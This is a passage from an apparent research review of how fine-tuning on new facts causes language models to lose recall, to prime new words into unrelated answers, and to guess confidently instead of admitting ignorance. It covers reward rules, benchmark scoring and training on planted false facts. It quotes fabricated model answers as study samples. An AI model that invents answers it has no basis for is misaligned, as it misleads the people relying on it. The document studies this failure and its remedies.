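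Suppose that 0.43 of every similarity comes from the shared part. Subtracting it leaves an average of 0.02 for identifiers and 0.28 for city-like names. Ignoring variation between pairs, *S* is now 400 for a million identifiers and 784 for 10,000 city-like names, which puts the two in the right order. The figure of 0.43 is invented, and testing this explanation would require measuring the shared part.

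If the new answers are lopsided, the shared part can do a lot of damage. Palit and colleagues trained a small transformer on two sets of invented biographies, A and B, then fine-tuned it on new people whose facts overlapped only with those in B. Recall of A collapsed well before the model had learned the new facts. As the model learned them, recall of A partly recovered, even though A never reappeared in the training data. It then declined slowly.

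In their explanation, early training pushes all representations in the same direction, which favors the kind of answer found in the new facts. The facts in A are still stored, but the model gives these answers instead. A normalization layer also rescales the network's activity to a fixed size, so a large common shift shrinks the differences between facts. Once the model has learned the individual new facts, the shift interferes with them, and training reverses it. Meanwhile, small changes specific to each old fact accumulate and cause the slow decline. In a pre-trained language model, removing a single direction from each weight update restored recall of old facts.

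Interference can therefore cause a sudden loss across many unrelated facts. This would look like the sudden change in a general disposition that the trait account predicts, even though caution did not cause the loss.

A model that can no longer answer questions about a fact may still retain some information about it. In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) taught Qwen3-4B twenty invented facts, one after another. When they taught each fact by repeating a single statement in two formats, the final model correctly answered only 1% of questions about the first nineteen. But for facts on which it failed every question, the log-probability of the original statement kept a median of 69% of the increase it had gained when the model learned the fact. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) similarly reports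 that, in transformers trained on artificial grammars, fine-tuning suppressed old behavior quickly, while the internal information behind it decayed much later.

The results for the twenty facts also suggest that number and similarity don't explain everything. When O'Neill and colleagues taught the same facts through varied examples, including paraphrases, questions and consequences, the model still answered 46% of questions about the earlier facts. A further test showed that this depended on how they taught the later facts, and hardly at all on how they had taught the earlier ones. These facts were new to the model and mostly conflicted with common knowledge, so they were presumably more fragile than facts from pre-training.

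### Remedies that test the cause

Kaplan and colleagues used two ways of preventing recall loss to learn more about its cause. In self-distillation, they first trained the model for one epoch on known facts and saved a copy. They then continued training on known and new facts together, with a penalty for drifting from the saved copy's outputs:

total loss = loss on the training answers + *λ* × divergence from the saved copy's probabilities

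The penalty used the divergence on the training questions only, so it did not directly protect any of the test facts. Even so, recall loss fell from about 15 points to 2, and the model learned nearly as many new facts as before.

Penalizing weight movement barely helped, as the second row of the table shows, and LoRA did only a little better. This suggests that the trouble wasn't simply that the weights had moved too far, since the penalty should then have worked as well.

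| Training method | Accuracy on held-out known facts | New facts learned |
|---|---|---|
| ordinary fine-tuning | 78.0% | 94.6% |
| penalty on weight movement | 80.9% | 94.9% |
| LoRA, best setting | 83.4% | 94.8% |
| self-distillation | 90.8% | 93.4% |
| attention layers only | 93.1% | 1.0% |
| known facts only | 95.8% | none in training |

The associative memory suggests why. A penalty on weight movement treats all changes of the same size alike, whether or not they overlap with stored facts, whereas a penalty on outputs directly opposes changes in the scores of competing answers. In the test with 10,000 city-like names, the researchers applied the output penalty only to the 76 tokens to which the saved copy gave the highest probabilities at each position. Recall fell by about 3 points, compared with about 10 when they chose 76 tokens at random or used no penalty.

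The attention-layer test is stronger evidence against the behavioral explanation than the success of self-distillation, because a penalty on outputs would also restrain a general habit of answering. When the researchers updated only the attention layers, the model was trained on thousands of unfamiliar questions with confident answers and learned the question format, but it learned just 1% of the new facts and its recall barely fell. Training on such examples is evidently not enough to cause the damage. This agrees with Gekhman and colleagues' experiments, where recall loss began late.

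Updating only a transformer's feed-forward layers, with the attention weights frozen, caused as much recall loss as ordinary fine-tuning. This is some evidence against Ghosal and colleagues' explanation that training shifts attention away from names. But attention could still have shifted, because the altered feed-forward layers change the input to later attention layers.

Limiting training to the attention layers doesn't always prevent recall loss. It failed to in two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, so the researchers had to train only one matrix within each attention layer. Across their tests on the small model, recall loss rose with the number of new facts the model learned, whichever layers they trained.

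Both remedies also worked on ordinary instruction data, where facts appear only incidentally. After fine-tuning on 15,000 such examples, held-out recall ended 7.4 points below its peak with ordinary training, 1.7 points below with self-distillation, and 0.9 points below when only the attention layers were trained. The test had 229 questions, so each question counts for about 0.4 points.

### Which old facts suffer

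The invented-city experiment varied the new facts and tested one set of old ones. It did not compare losses on near and distant subjects within the same model, the comparison a reader would most want for contracts and chemistry. Dang and colleagues made that comparison using invented people, each with a birth year, a death year, a university major and a university. They first taught Qwen2.5-1.5B about some of these people. Then, as in their experiment with real questions, they fine-tuned it on data in which one of the four types of fact was entirely new.

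When the new facts were birth years, accuracy on other people's birth years fell from 54.9% to 25.2%. Accuracy fell much less on death years (65.0% to 61.8%), majors (51.9% to 51.3%) and universities (44.2% to 43.0%).

The loss was even more concentrated in larger models. The table shows this loss as a share of the accuracy the model reached when all the training facts were known.

| Model | Same type of fact | Other three types | Real-world facts |
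|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | −81% | −2% | −13% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | −74% | −3% | −10% |

The damage is very uneven, but it reaches well beyond the subject of the new facts. The real-world facts are the fairer test of how far it spreads, because known training examples protected the other three types. Losing a tenth of the model's accuracy on unrelated questions is not negligible.

Keeping known facts of the same type in the training data also limited the damage. When Dang and colleagues replaced only some facts of one type with new ones and kept the rest, performance fell gradually. When they removed the remaining known facts, even a small number of new facts caused severe losses.

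It is less obvious what makes two questions similar. Dang and colleagues tested this by rewriting questions that required some reasoning, such as which of two people died first. One rewrite asked who died later, which changes the meaning but hardly changes the wording. Another kept the meaning but changed the wording, asking the model to identify the individual who died "at an earlier date". They then measured how much training on new facts in the original format lowered accuracy on each version.

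| Wording | Meaning | Shared tokens | Fall in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| same | same | 100% | 25.6% |
| similar | same | 97% | 18.8% |
| similar | different | 89% | 16.6% |
| different | same | 62% | 6.7% |
| different | different | 52% | 5.9% |

Changing the wording reduced the damage far more than changing the meaning. This is also relevant to the invented cities, whose names Kaplan and colleagues describe as semantically similar to real ones. "Bergadena" also shares tokens with Bergamo and Pasadena, and their experiment can't separate the effect of similar meaning from that of shared tokens.

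### How a new fact leaks into other answers

Fine-tuning can erase old answers, and it can also make a new fact turn up where it does not belong. Sun, Aksitov and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) trained models on 1,320 short texts, one per experiment, in *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*. Each text contained one of twelve keywords, each a color, place, job or food. In one text, vermilion was the color most often associated with joy. After training on it, the model wrote that polluted water is "often a muddy brown, but it can also be vermilion."

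The researchers call this priming and measure it by how much more probable the keyword becomes after unrelated prompts on the same theme:

priming = average of (probability after training ÷ probability before training)

A model can have a high score without having lost an old fact. If the probability of "vermilion" rises from 0.001% to 0.1%, the score is 100, but the model will still almost never output it.

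Priming was strong within a theme and much weaker, though still present, across themes. Learning about vermilion affected other questions about color more than questions about jobs. The pattern was clear after a model had seen a text just three times, 20 training steps apart.

The best predictor of priming was how improbable the keyword had been in its text before training. Keywords with a probability below about one in a thousand caused priming, and more probable ones caused very little. To test whether low probability was the cause, Sun and colleagues rewrote the texts that caused the most priming, adding intermediate explanations that made the keyword easier to predict. This reduced priming by a median of 75% in PaLM 2 and about 50% in Gemma and Llama. Discarding the largest 8% of weight updates reduced priming by 96% in PaLM 2. The model still learned the text with either method. The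 researchers do not know why discarding the largest updates works, or what mechanism causes priming.

The answer matters a lot in these experiments, but it hardly mattered in the invented-city experiment. The number of facts may explain the difference. Training on a single text pushes every related prompt toward the same word, while training on thousands of places spread evenly over many countries pushes in different directions, so the effects can cancel.

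Priming does not show that a model can reason from the new fact. Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize*, found that Qwen2.5-7B recalled 99.6% of newly learned biomedical facts but correctly answered only 12.4% of questions that required chaining two of them.

*What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?*, an online post, looked for a wider effect on what a model treats as true. Its author fine-tuned Llama-3 models with 3 and 8 billion parameters on tens of thousands of documents written as if a falsehood were true, such as the claim that cake batter should contain frozen butter. A probe then scored statements from 0 (false) to 1 (true).

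Beliefs about matters unrelated to the falsehood, such as whether sloths can hold their breath longer than dolphins, shifted in the smaller model but stayed largely stable in the larger one. But the larger model also separated obvious truths from obvious falsehoods less clearly. The gap between their average scores fell from 0.88 to between 0.67 and 0.78, depending on the falsehood it was trained on.

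The author concludes that exposure to false facts specifically weakens this separation. Two of the control experiments support this: training on travel bookings or ordinary assistant conversations left the separation at 0.88 or 0.89. But training on mathematics problems reduced it to 0.75, about as much as the false documents did, so a change of subject or style may be enough to weaken it. The samples were small, with 40 plainly true or false statements and 20 unrelated beliefs for each falsehood. A lower probe score also doesn't show that the model would answer any of these questions wrongly.

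### Recall is not the same as guessing

The invented-city experiment is strong evidence that a general habit of answering does not cause recall loss. The models may still have developed such a habit. Kaplan and colleagues tested them on questions the models had previously answered correctly, and did not measure how often the models guessed when they could not know the answer.

A model trained on a million identifiers has learned a million times to name a country for a place it knew nothing about, yet it keeps almost all of its recall. It might now name a country every time it is asked about a town that doesn't exist, and its recall score would be the same. In the two-stage account, its answering threshold could have dropped sharply while its stored facts remained intact.

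The model could also have learned a narrower habit than the one the researchers ruled out. It can easily distinguish an identifier from a city name, so it might learn to answer without a basis only for subjects that resemble those in training. This habit would also grow stronger as the names became more city-like, which could produce the graded results. The drift in the representations of old subjects is evidence for interference, but it doesn't rule out this narrower habit.

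Researchers could test this by taking a model that already abstains, teaching one copy 10,000 city-like names and a second copy 10,000 identifiers, then asking both about nonexistent towns, people and chemicals. If the training creates a general habit of answering, both copies should abstain less on all three subjects. If the change depends on similarity, the first copy should guess more than the second, and mostly about towns.

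## What decides whether a model guesses when it does not know?

Whether a model guesses depends largely on how it was trained to respond to questions it could not answer. A model trained on confident answers to such questions tends to answer other unfamiliar questions confidently too, while one trained on "I don't know" tends to abstain. This is Schulman's behavioral explanation. Kaplan and colleagues found evidence against it as an explanation of recall loss, but it has much stronger support as an explanation of guessing.

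### Correct answers that the model does not know

Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, compared the knowledge in a pre-trained model to a graph of facts. In this analogy, fine-tuning teaches the model a function that reads answers from the graph. In an example from the talk, reported by the technology news site The Decoder, a training set includes a question about the genre of Star Wars. The graph already contains the answer, science fiction, so the model learns to report stored facts. Another question is about the title of the spin-off film about Han Solo. If "Solo" isn't in the graph, the model learns to give a title without having that fact stored. Both training answers are correct, so checking them for errors would not reveal the problem.

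Goldberg (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, described two things a model can learn from an answer like "Solo". It may memorize that one answer, which Goldberg considered harmless but not very useful. Or it may learn a habit that carries over to other questions, which in this case can only be making up answers. The experiments on recall suggest that memorizing can also do harm.

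Readers of Goldberg's essay objected that ordinary fine-tuning can change every weight, so it adds the answer "Solo" to the model's knowledge instead of teaching the model to answer without knowing it. That may be true by the end of training, but the PaLM model that Gekhman and colleagues trained learned unknown facts slowly, so for many epochs it was being trained to give answers it could not yet recall. Another reader pointed to OpenAI's InstructGPT results, in which supervised fine-tuning reduced hallucination. Those results compare kinds of training, whereas Schulman's argument is about the difference between training on familiar and unfamiliar examples.

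In *instruction tuning and autoregressive distribution shift*, the blogger nostalgebraist traces part of the guessing problem to pre-training. The people who wrote the training text often had knowledge that the model lacks. If a physics professor writes that a certain method is the best in the field, the model can predict the rest of the document better by taking this as true. When the model generates text, it treats its own inventions as true too and builds on them. Instruction tuning makes this worse by steering the model toward text that an ideal expert would write, and such an expert rarely admits confusion. One reader replied that o1, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, sometimes noticed a gap in its knowledge and worked out the missing fact, so training can evidently weaken the tendency.

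Nostalgebraist also points out that people who write training answers can write a correct answer just by finding out what is true. To know when "I don't know" is the right label, they also have to find out what the model knows, which takes more work. Ordinary training data will therefore contain many confident answers that the model has no basis for, even if its writers are all careful.

In *Exploring the Knowledge Mismatch Hypothesis*, Wee and Baghdadi (2024) tested the effect of training a model on labels based on another model's knowledge. They asked LLaMA 7B a large set of trivia questions, kept the correct answers and replaced the wrong ones with "I don't know". They made a second set of labels in the same way from the answers of LLaMA 13B, which could answer more of them correctly. They then trained the 7B model on each set. The table shows the 7B model's replies to 17,524 new questions,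 averaged over models trained for one to five epochs.

| Labels follow the knowledge of | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| the 7B model itself | 7,043 | 704 | 9,777 |
| the 13B model | 7,830 | 1,491 | 8,202 |

Wrong answers roughly doubled, which Wee and Baghdadi take as confirmation of Schulman's idea. But the larger model's labels also contained fewer "I don't know" answers, which alone could have made the trained model less cautious. About half of its roughly 1,570 extra answers were right, as one might expect if it had simply lowered its threshold for answering. To separate the two explanations, a researcher has to keep the number of "I don't know" labels fixed and change only which questions have them.

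### The blind guess

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, ran that comparison and proposed a mechanism for the behavior. When a training question is familiar, the model already associates it with the answer, and fine-tuning has little left to do. When it is unfamiliar, learning the specific answer is hard. The model can still lower its training loss by finding one response that does fairly well on all the unfamiliar examples together. Kang and colleagues call this a "blind guess":

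*P*_unf(*y*) = the distribution *P*(*y*) that minimizes Σ *L*(*P*(*y*), *s*ᵢ)

The sum covers only the unfamiliar examples. *P*(*y*) assigns a probability to each possible response *y*, *s*ᵢ is the training signal for example *i* (a target answer or a reward), and *L* is the loss. The guess is blind because *P*(*y*) doesn't depend on the question. Kang and colleagues hypothesize that the model learns this response during fine-tuning and falls back on it whenever a later question is unfamiliar.

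In supervised fine-tuning, the loss on an answer is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it. When the model doesn't know the answer, it minimizes its average loss by giving each option a probability equal to its frequency among the unfamiliar examples. Suppose half of these answers are B and half are C. Spreading the probability evenly over A, B, C and D gives an average loss of ln 4, or about 1.39, per question, while splitting it between B and C gives ln 2, or about 0.69. If every unfamiliar example has the answer "I don't know", the model can reach zero loss on them by always giving that reply, without learning any new facts.

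Kang and colleagues tested the hypothesis on Llama 2 7B using MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, and TriviaQA, a set of questions with short answers. They counted an MMLU question as unfamiliar if the pre-trained model gave the right letter a probability below about 70%, and a TriviaQA question as unfamiliar if more than six of 12 sampled answers were wrong. Both standards are looser than Gekhman and colleagues' Unknown category, since the model can get some of these questions right. For each set, they trained several copies of the model and varied the answers attached to the examples.

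| Training data | Replies as test questions became less familiar |
|---|---|
| MMLU, unfamiliar answers spread evenly over A to D | moved toward equal odds on all four letters |
| MMLU, unfamiliar answers half B and half C | moved toward half B and half C |
| TriviaQA, true answers throughout | more and more wrong answers |
| TriviaQA, "I don't know" on unfamiliar questions | more and more "I don't know" |
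| TriviaQA, as many "I don't know" labels placed at random | same mixture at every level of familiarity |

The best evidence that the model guessed blindly is that it favored B and C on hard exam questions. Nothing about those questions favors either letter, and the familiar training answers were spread evenly over all four. The model still favored the right letter on familiar questions, so it had not simply learned to prefer B and C regardless of the question.

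The TriviaQA run with true answers is weaker evidence, because any model makes more mistakes as questions get harder. The formula also can't be literally correct there. If the guess ignored the question completely, the model would be as likely to name a film when asked for a city as when asked for a film. A real model can at least choose an answer of the right type, like the "actor" in Ghosal and colleagues' shortcut. The guess probably ignores only the particular subject of the question.

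### Why the random labels matter

The last two models in the table learned from the same number of "I don't know" answers, but only the model whose labels matched what it did not know learned to abstain more on unfamiliar questions. The other declined familiar and unfamiliar questions at about the same rate. This suggests that abstention does not depend only on a general caution that each "I don't know" answer strengthens, since the two models would then have behaved alike.

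The curve that Kumaran and colleagues fitted, which relates the chance of declining to confidence, makes the difference easier to see. Ignoring question difficulty, random labels push the slope *b₁* to zero. If 40% of the labels are "I don't know", the best fit is *b₀* = ln(0.4 ÷ 0.6), or about −0.41, and the model declines 40% of the time however confident it is. With labels that follow its knowledge, the slope becomes strongly negative. (Kang and colleagues did not fit this curve, and the 40% is only for illustration.)

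This is a problem for the simplest form of the trait account, in which training only adjusts one level of caution. Training can also strengthen or remove the link between caution and knowledge. However, training on random labels did produce a model that often declined questions it could have answered, so fine-tuning can create a general tendency to abstain that is unrelated to what the model knows.

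The control also helps interpret Wee and Baghdadi's result. The placement of the labels clearly matters, as they supposed, but their experiment doesn't show how much of the increase in wrong answers came from placement and how much from having fewer "I don't know" labels.

### When guessing pays

Reinforcement learning gives the model a score for its own replies instead of a target answer to copy. Schulman thought it was needed to teach a model when to express uncertainty. Goldberg noted that if a model never says "I don't know", the trainer has no such reply to reward. Kang and colleagues avoided this problem by starting from models they had already trained to abstain on 50% of MMLU questions or 40% of TriviaQA questions.

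They then compared two scoring rules. Under both, a correct answer earned +2 and a wrong answer −3. Abstaining earned −3 under one rule and 0 under the other. If the model's chance of being right is *p*, the expected reward for answering is

2*p* − 3(1 − *p*) = 5*p* − 3

A random guess among four options has a 25% chance of being right, so it is worth −1.75 on average. That is better than −3 but worse than 0.

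| Chance of being right | Expected reward for answering | Best choice if abstaining earns −3 | Best choice if abstaining earns 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | −1.75 | answer | abstain |
| 50% | −0.50 | answer | abstain |
| 60% | 0 | answer | either |
| 80% | +1.00 | answer | answer |

When abstaining earns 0, the model should answer only if it is more than 60% likely to be right. When abstaining is as bad as a wrong answer, it should answer if it has any chance of being right. On familiar questions, models trained under either rule gave higher probability to the right answer. As questions became less familiar, the model trained under the first rule abstained more often, while the model trained under the second guessed at random more often. The questions and the starting model were the same, so the difference must come from the value of abstaining.

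The blind guess applies only to questions the model knows nothing about, and Kang and colleagues acknowledge that many real questions are partly familiar. The 60% rule also applies to those, provided the model has a usable estimate of its chance of answering correctly.

Reward models, which score another model's replies during reinforcement learning, showed the same pattern. Those that Kang and colleagues trained to judge whether an answer was correct learned to approve unfamiliar answers in general if the unfamiliar examples in training were all correct, and to reject them if those examples were all incorrect. A reward model that approves unfamiliar answers will encourage the model it scores to make things up.

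This made a large difference to longer texts. After supervised fine-tuning alone, 47% of the facts in Llama 2 7B's short biographies and 45% of those in its plot summaries were true. Reinforcement learning raised these figures to 53% and 54% with a reward model trained on GPT-3.5's writing, and to 64% and 80% with one trained on Llama's own writing. The unfamiliar claims in Llama's own writing were mostly false, so the second reward model learned to give such claims low scores. Asked about an obscure program called *Sam and Friends*, the supervised model made up a small yellow dog and a boy named Jimmy. The model trained with the second reward model wrote only that it was a series of short films featuring puppets, which was still partly wrong but contained far less invention.

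### Tests that reward a guess

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) apply similar arithmetic to the tests developers use to judge their models. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and none for anything else, so a model with even a 1% chance of being right scores higher on average by guessing than by saying "I don't know". Of ten popular tests Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for abstaining, and the tenth gave partial credit at most.

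They propose stating a confidence target *t* in each question and giving one point for a correct answer, zero for abstaining, and a deduction of *t* ÷ (1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. Answering then raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above *t*. The deduction is one point at a target of 50% and nine points at 90%. Halving the rewards in Kang and colleagues' second rule gives +1 for a correct answer and −1.5 for a wrong one, which matches this scheme at a target of 60%.

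*Why language models hallucinate* (2025), OpenAI's summary for general readers, compares an older and a newer model on SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, answered 24% of the questions correctly and 75% incorrectly, and abstained on 1%. The newer one, gpt-5-thinking-mini, answered 22% correctly and 26% incorrectly, and abstained on 52%. Ranking the models by correct answers puts o4-mini first, although it made almost three times as many errors.

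A test can encourage guessing even if developers don't train on it directly, because they also use scores to choose data, training methods and finished models. A method that reduces guessing may therefore appear to make a model worse. To illustrate this, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, had four leading models of late 2025 answer each SimpleQA question twice. If a model then judged that its two answers disagreed, it abstained. The shares of wrong answers below are calculated from the published scores.

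| Model | Correct, single answer | Correct, with check | Wrong, single answer | Wrong, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

The check removed many more wrong answers than right ones, but accuracy fell for all four models, so someone choosing methods by accuracy alone would have rejected it each time.

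The researchers also told the models the scoring rule. With a one-point penalty for each error, GPT-5's score rose from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22 when the question stated the rule. All four models abstained more as the stated penalty grew, but not nearly enough. Without the consistency check, all four scored below zero when the penalty was three or nine points, so they would have done better by never answering.

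This is good evidence that accuracy scores favor guessing, but it doesn't show how much of the guessing in current models comes from those scores. Kang and colleagues tested the cause more directly, though only in one small model. They changed the reward for abstaining during reinforcement learning, and the model's behavior changed with it.

### Where guessing begins

Kalai and colleagues also show that some guessing is already present after pre-training, even if the training text contains no errors. Their proof compares writing a correct statement with the easier task of recognizing one. Take a collection that is half valid statements and half random errors, and classify a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1 ÷ |*E*|, where |*E*| is the number of possible errors. Then

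error rate ≥ 2 × (share misclassified) − |*V*| ÷ |*E*| − *δ*

where |*V*| is the number of valid statements and *δ* measures how badly calibrated the model is. For a person's birthday there are 364 wrong dates and two valid replies, the right date and "I don't know", so |*V*| ÷ |*E*| is only about 0.005. If a well-calibrated model misclassified 30% of the birthday statements, it would give a wrong date at least 59% of the time.

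A model can't work out a birthday it hasn't learned, because birthdays follow no pattern. The researchers prove that, for facts like these, a well-calibrated pre-trained model's error rate is at least roughly the share that appear exactly once in its training text. If 20% of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

A model that always says "I don't know" makes no errors, but it no longer matches the text it learned from, so *δ* is large. Later training can therefore reduce guessing below this limit. The limit follows the same logic as the blind guess, since a model that can't tell which answer is right lowers its loss by spreading probability over the plausible ones. Fine-tuning can replace that spread with "I don't know", or reinforce it with thousands more confident answers.

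### One fallback, many triggers

Together, these results suggest that a model can learn one general response to questions it can't answer, and that whether it gives that response depends on how familiar each question is. In Kang and colleagues' formula, the fallback is the same for every unfamiliar question, which is similar to the trait account, but familiarity varies from fact to fact, which is closer to the per-fact account. A model fine-tuned on contracts between invented companies might therefore also learn to guess about chemicals it doesn't know, while still answering correctly about the ones it does.

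Newer work is consistent with this, but there seems to be no published repeat of the B-and-C test on a recent model. *PhantomBench* (2026), a test built from concepts that don't exist, found that models treat them much as they treat rare real ones. This suggests that unfamiliarity is the trigger, whether or not the concept exists. Zucchet and colleagues found that their small models were less confident when guessing about unseen people than when answering about people they had learned about, so confidence still partly separated the two groups. Neither study varied the answers given to unfamiliar training examples, so neither tests what sets the fallback.

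The formula does not depend on subject, so it also predicts that a fallback learned on one topic should appear on all others. Kang and colleagues did not test this, because they drew their test questions from the same sets as the training questions. MMLU covers many subjects, but so did the training questions taken from it. A fallback that applies across a broad exam might still not carry over from training on contracts alone to questions about chemistry.

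The two effects may also differ in timing. Blind guessing helps the model most early in training, before it has memorized the new answers, whereas PaLM's loss of recall came mostly after that point. The model in which Kaplan and colleagues trained only the attention layers learned almost no new facts, but its training should still have encouraged blind guessing. Testing it on unanswerable questions would show whether a model can learn to guess confidently without losing its old knowledge.

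## Does learning a few facts stop a model from admitting ignorance?

Fine-tuning a chat model on a few hundred invented facts can stop it from admitting ignorance, even on subjects unrelated to those facts. In another experiment, training on a single fact cut a model's refusals by three quarters. These results are the most direct evidence for the trait account. The cause is less certain because the training data was new to the models and also answered every question, and either feature could explain the results.

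### Unrelated questions

Shen and colleagues fine-tuned separate copies of two chat models, Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on each of three sets of facts. PISTOL has 20 questions and answers about each of 20 contracts between invented companies, or 400 in all. TOFU has 20 about each of 200 invented authors, or 4,000 in all. For the third set, GPT-4o wrote questions about news from the first half of 2025, after both models' training data ended. The researchers don't give the size of this set.

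They then asked each copy 187 questions about things that don't exist, such as the lifespan of a creature from "RYFUNOP" and the rules of the imaginary sport "ftszeqohwq". Twenty people helped judge the replies. A reply counted as abstention only if it clearly admitted ignorance and showed that the model had understood the question, so a bare "I don't know" might not count.

The table shows the percentage of questions each copy declined to answer. "Replay" adds one example of declining to the training data for each new fact. SEAT is the researchers' own method.

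| Training method | Llama, contracts | Llama, authors | Llama, news | Qwen, contracts | Qwen, authors | Qwen, news |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| full fine-tuning | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| LoRA | 0 | 13 | 0 | 5 | 15 | 6 |
| replay | 81 | 49 | 65 | 64 | 73 | 78 |
| SEAT | 95 | 98 | 98 | 100 | 99 | 100 |

After full fine-tuning, no copy declined any question. A program that searched the replies for common admissions of ignorance also found none, so strict judging can't explain the result. The researchers say they checked before fine-tuning that both models could decline such questions, but their results table has no scores from that stage.

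Answers to the question about Kevin Farrell's announcement show what replaced the refusals. Copies of Llama trained on the contracts by other methods named George Friedman, Abdul Quader and Randy Castillo. Another replied "Abraham Accords", a set of diplomatic agreements. The models are unlikely to have memorized these replies in training, because the contract questions ask about details such as addresses and cooling-off periods for companies with names like Wnzatj SAS. The models had learned to give an answer, usually one of the right kind, which here was a person's name.

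The per-fact account does not easily explain this result. Contracts share little with imaginary sports, at least on the surface, and training on TOFU did no more harm than training on PISTOL, although TOFU has ten times as many questions. With LoRA, the copies trained on TOFU retained slightly more abstention than those trained on PISTOL. The two datasets also differ in subject, so this is only a rough test of whether the number of facts matters.

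Protecting particular weights did not help much. Shen and colleagues tried elastic weight consolidation, which penalizes changes to the weights that matter most for an earlier skill. They identified those weights using questions the original model could not answer. Even so, the trained copies declined to answer at most 15% of the test questions.

### A single fact

*How Much Knowledge Can You Pack into a LoRA Adapter* (Pletenev, Marina and colleagues, 2025) tested how much new knowledge a model can absorb safely by varying the number of new facts it was trained on. The facts were real ones from DBpedia, a database built from Wikipedia, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had never answered questions about them correctly. After training, the researchers tested the model on all 21,036 questions in their collection. Before training, it had declined to answer 3,189 of them, or 15%.

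In some runs, the researchers added facts the model already got right every time. The table shows how many questions the model declined to answer after each run.

| New facts in training | New facts only | One known fact added per new fact | Ten known facts added per new fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 758 | 816 | 0 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 500 | not reported | 1 | 0 |

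One new fact removed 76% of the refusals, and ten removed all of them, as the trait account predicts.

Recall and abstention also changed separately. Before training, the model always answered 2,732 of the questions correctly. After it learned one new fact, there were only five of these it never got right, while 2,431 refusals disappeared. In the two-stage account, the answering threshold had dropped and the stored facts had barely changed. Learning ten new facts did affect memory, and there were then 409 of the 2,732 that the model never got right.

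Training on "one fact" was more intensive than it sounds, because the model saw the fact ten times, at a learning rate 100 times the one Shen and colleagues used for LoRA. The original model also guessed on at least 78% of the 14,373 questions for which it had no correct answer. This minimum assumes that all its refusals were among those questions.

The new guesses were sometimes repetitive. After training on ten facts, the model gave less than half as many different answers as before, and "Alençon", a town in Normandy, appeared 9,393 times, which resembles blind guessing. Training on 50 and 100 new facts brought back most of the variety but not the refusals.

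Fewer refusals could be an improvement if the model had been declining questions it could answer, but there is only slight evidence of this. After training on ten new facts, the model went from never right to always right on 111 questions. The original model had declined about 23 of those, which is less than 1% of the refusals that disappeared.

### Confidence about strangers

Pletenev and colleagues describe their model as more confident, but they counted refusals rather than measuring confidence. Zucchet and colleagues measured confidence and found that their small models were overconfident about people who were not in the training data.

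The method compares the model with an ideal guesser that relies only on how common each university is in the population. The guesser's loss is the baseline, and a model with a higher loss on unseen people must be giving too much probability to wrong answers.

Suppose there are four equally common universities. A model that gives each one 25% has an average loss of about 1.39. If it instead gives 91% to one university and 3% to each of the others, without knowing anything about the person, it is right a quarter of the time and its average loss is

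0.25 × (−ln 0.91) + 0.75 × (−ln 0.03) ≈ 2.65

The models first learned only the overall frequencies. For a while they did no better than the ideal guesser, even on people in the training data. Once they started learning facts about those individuals, their loss on 16,000 unseen people rose above the ideal guesser's, even without any fine-tuning.

Zucchet and colleagues suggest a reason that fits the per-fact account. If a model stores facts by name, as in an associative memory, an unfamiliar name that resembles stored ones may retrieve their facts. Storing more people in the same number of neurons would crowd the names together and make unfamiliar ones harder to recognize as unfamiliar. They did not test this systematically, but they found that gradually increasing the number of people during training made no significant difference to the models' confidence.

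If chat models are also overconfident after pre-training, fine-tuning on new facts may only undo their habit of declining to answer, without teaching them anything new about guessing. Experiments on these small models can't test this, because the models had never learned to decline.

### Learning facts without losing abstention

SEAT keeps abstention close to its original level while the model learns nearly all the new facts. It makes two changes to ordinary fine-tuning. First, it trains a randomly chosen fifth of the weights and freezes the rest. Second, it adds a penalty:

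total loss = loss on the training answers + *γ* × divergence from the original model on questions with swapped names

Shen and colleagues set *γ* to 1. They made the extra questions by replacing the subject of each training question with a random invented name. The original model would admit ignorance if asked about a contract involving an invented company, so the penalty trains the new model to do the same. Kaplan and colleagues' self-distillation used a similar penalty to protect recall, but applied it to the training questions themselves.

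The researchers tested the two parts separately on Llama, using the contracts.

| Weights trained | Penalty | Questions declined |
|---|---|---|
| all | no | 0% |
| all | yes | 63% |
| one fifth | no | 81% |
| one fifth | yes | 95% |

The second row matters most for the trait account. The penalty applied only to questions about contracts, but the model kept much of its tendency to abstain on questions about imaginary creatures and sports. Keeping a model cautious about one subject can evidently keep it cautious about others.

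Freezing weights also helped, but training fewer values can't be the whole reason. LoRA trains far fewer still, yet the Llama copy trained with it on the contracts never declined to answer. A low learning rate doesn't explain the benefit either, since the copies with frozen weights used a higher rate than full fine-tuning did.

Abstention seems harder to preserve on questions that resemble the new facts. After a fifth of its weights were trained without the penalty, Llama still declined 81% of the questions about nonexistent things, but when asked for the delivery address in a contract it had never seen, it invented one on Rue Pasteur in Brussels. With the penalty, it replied that it had no information about the contract. This is a single example, but it suggests that there is a local effect, as the per-fact account predicts, in addition to the general one.

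SEAT's copies answered about 99% of a set of well-known factual questions correctly, so their scores on these tests did not come from declining to answer everything.

### Teaching refusals along with facts

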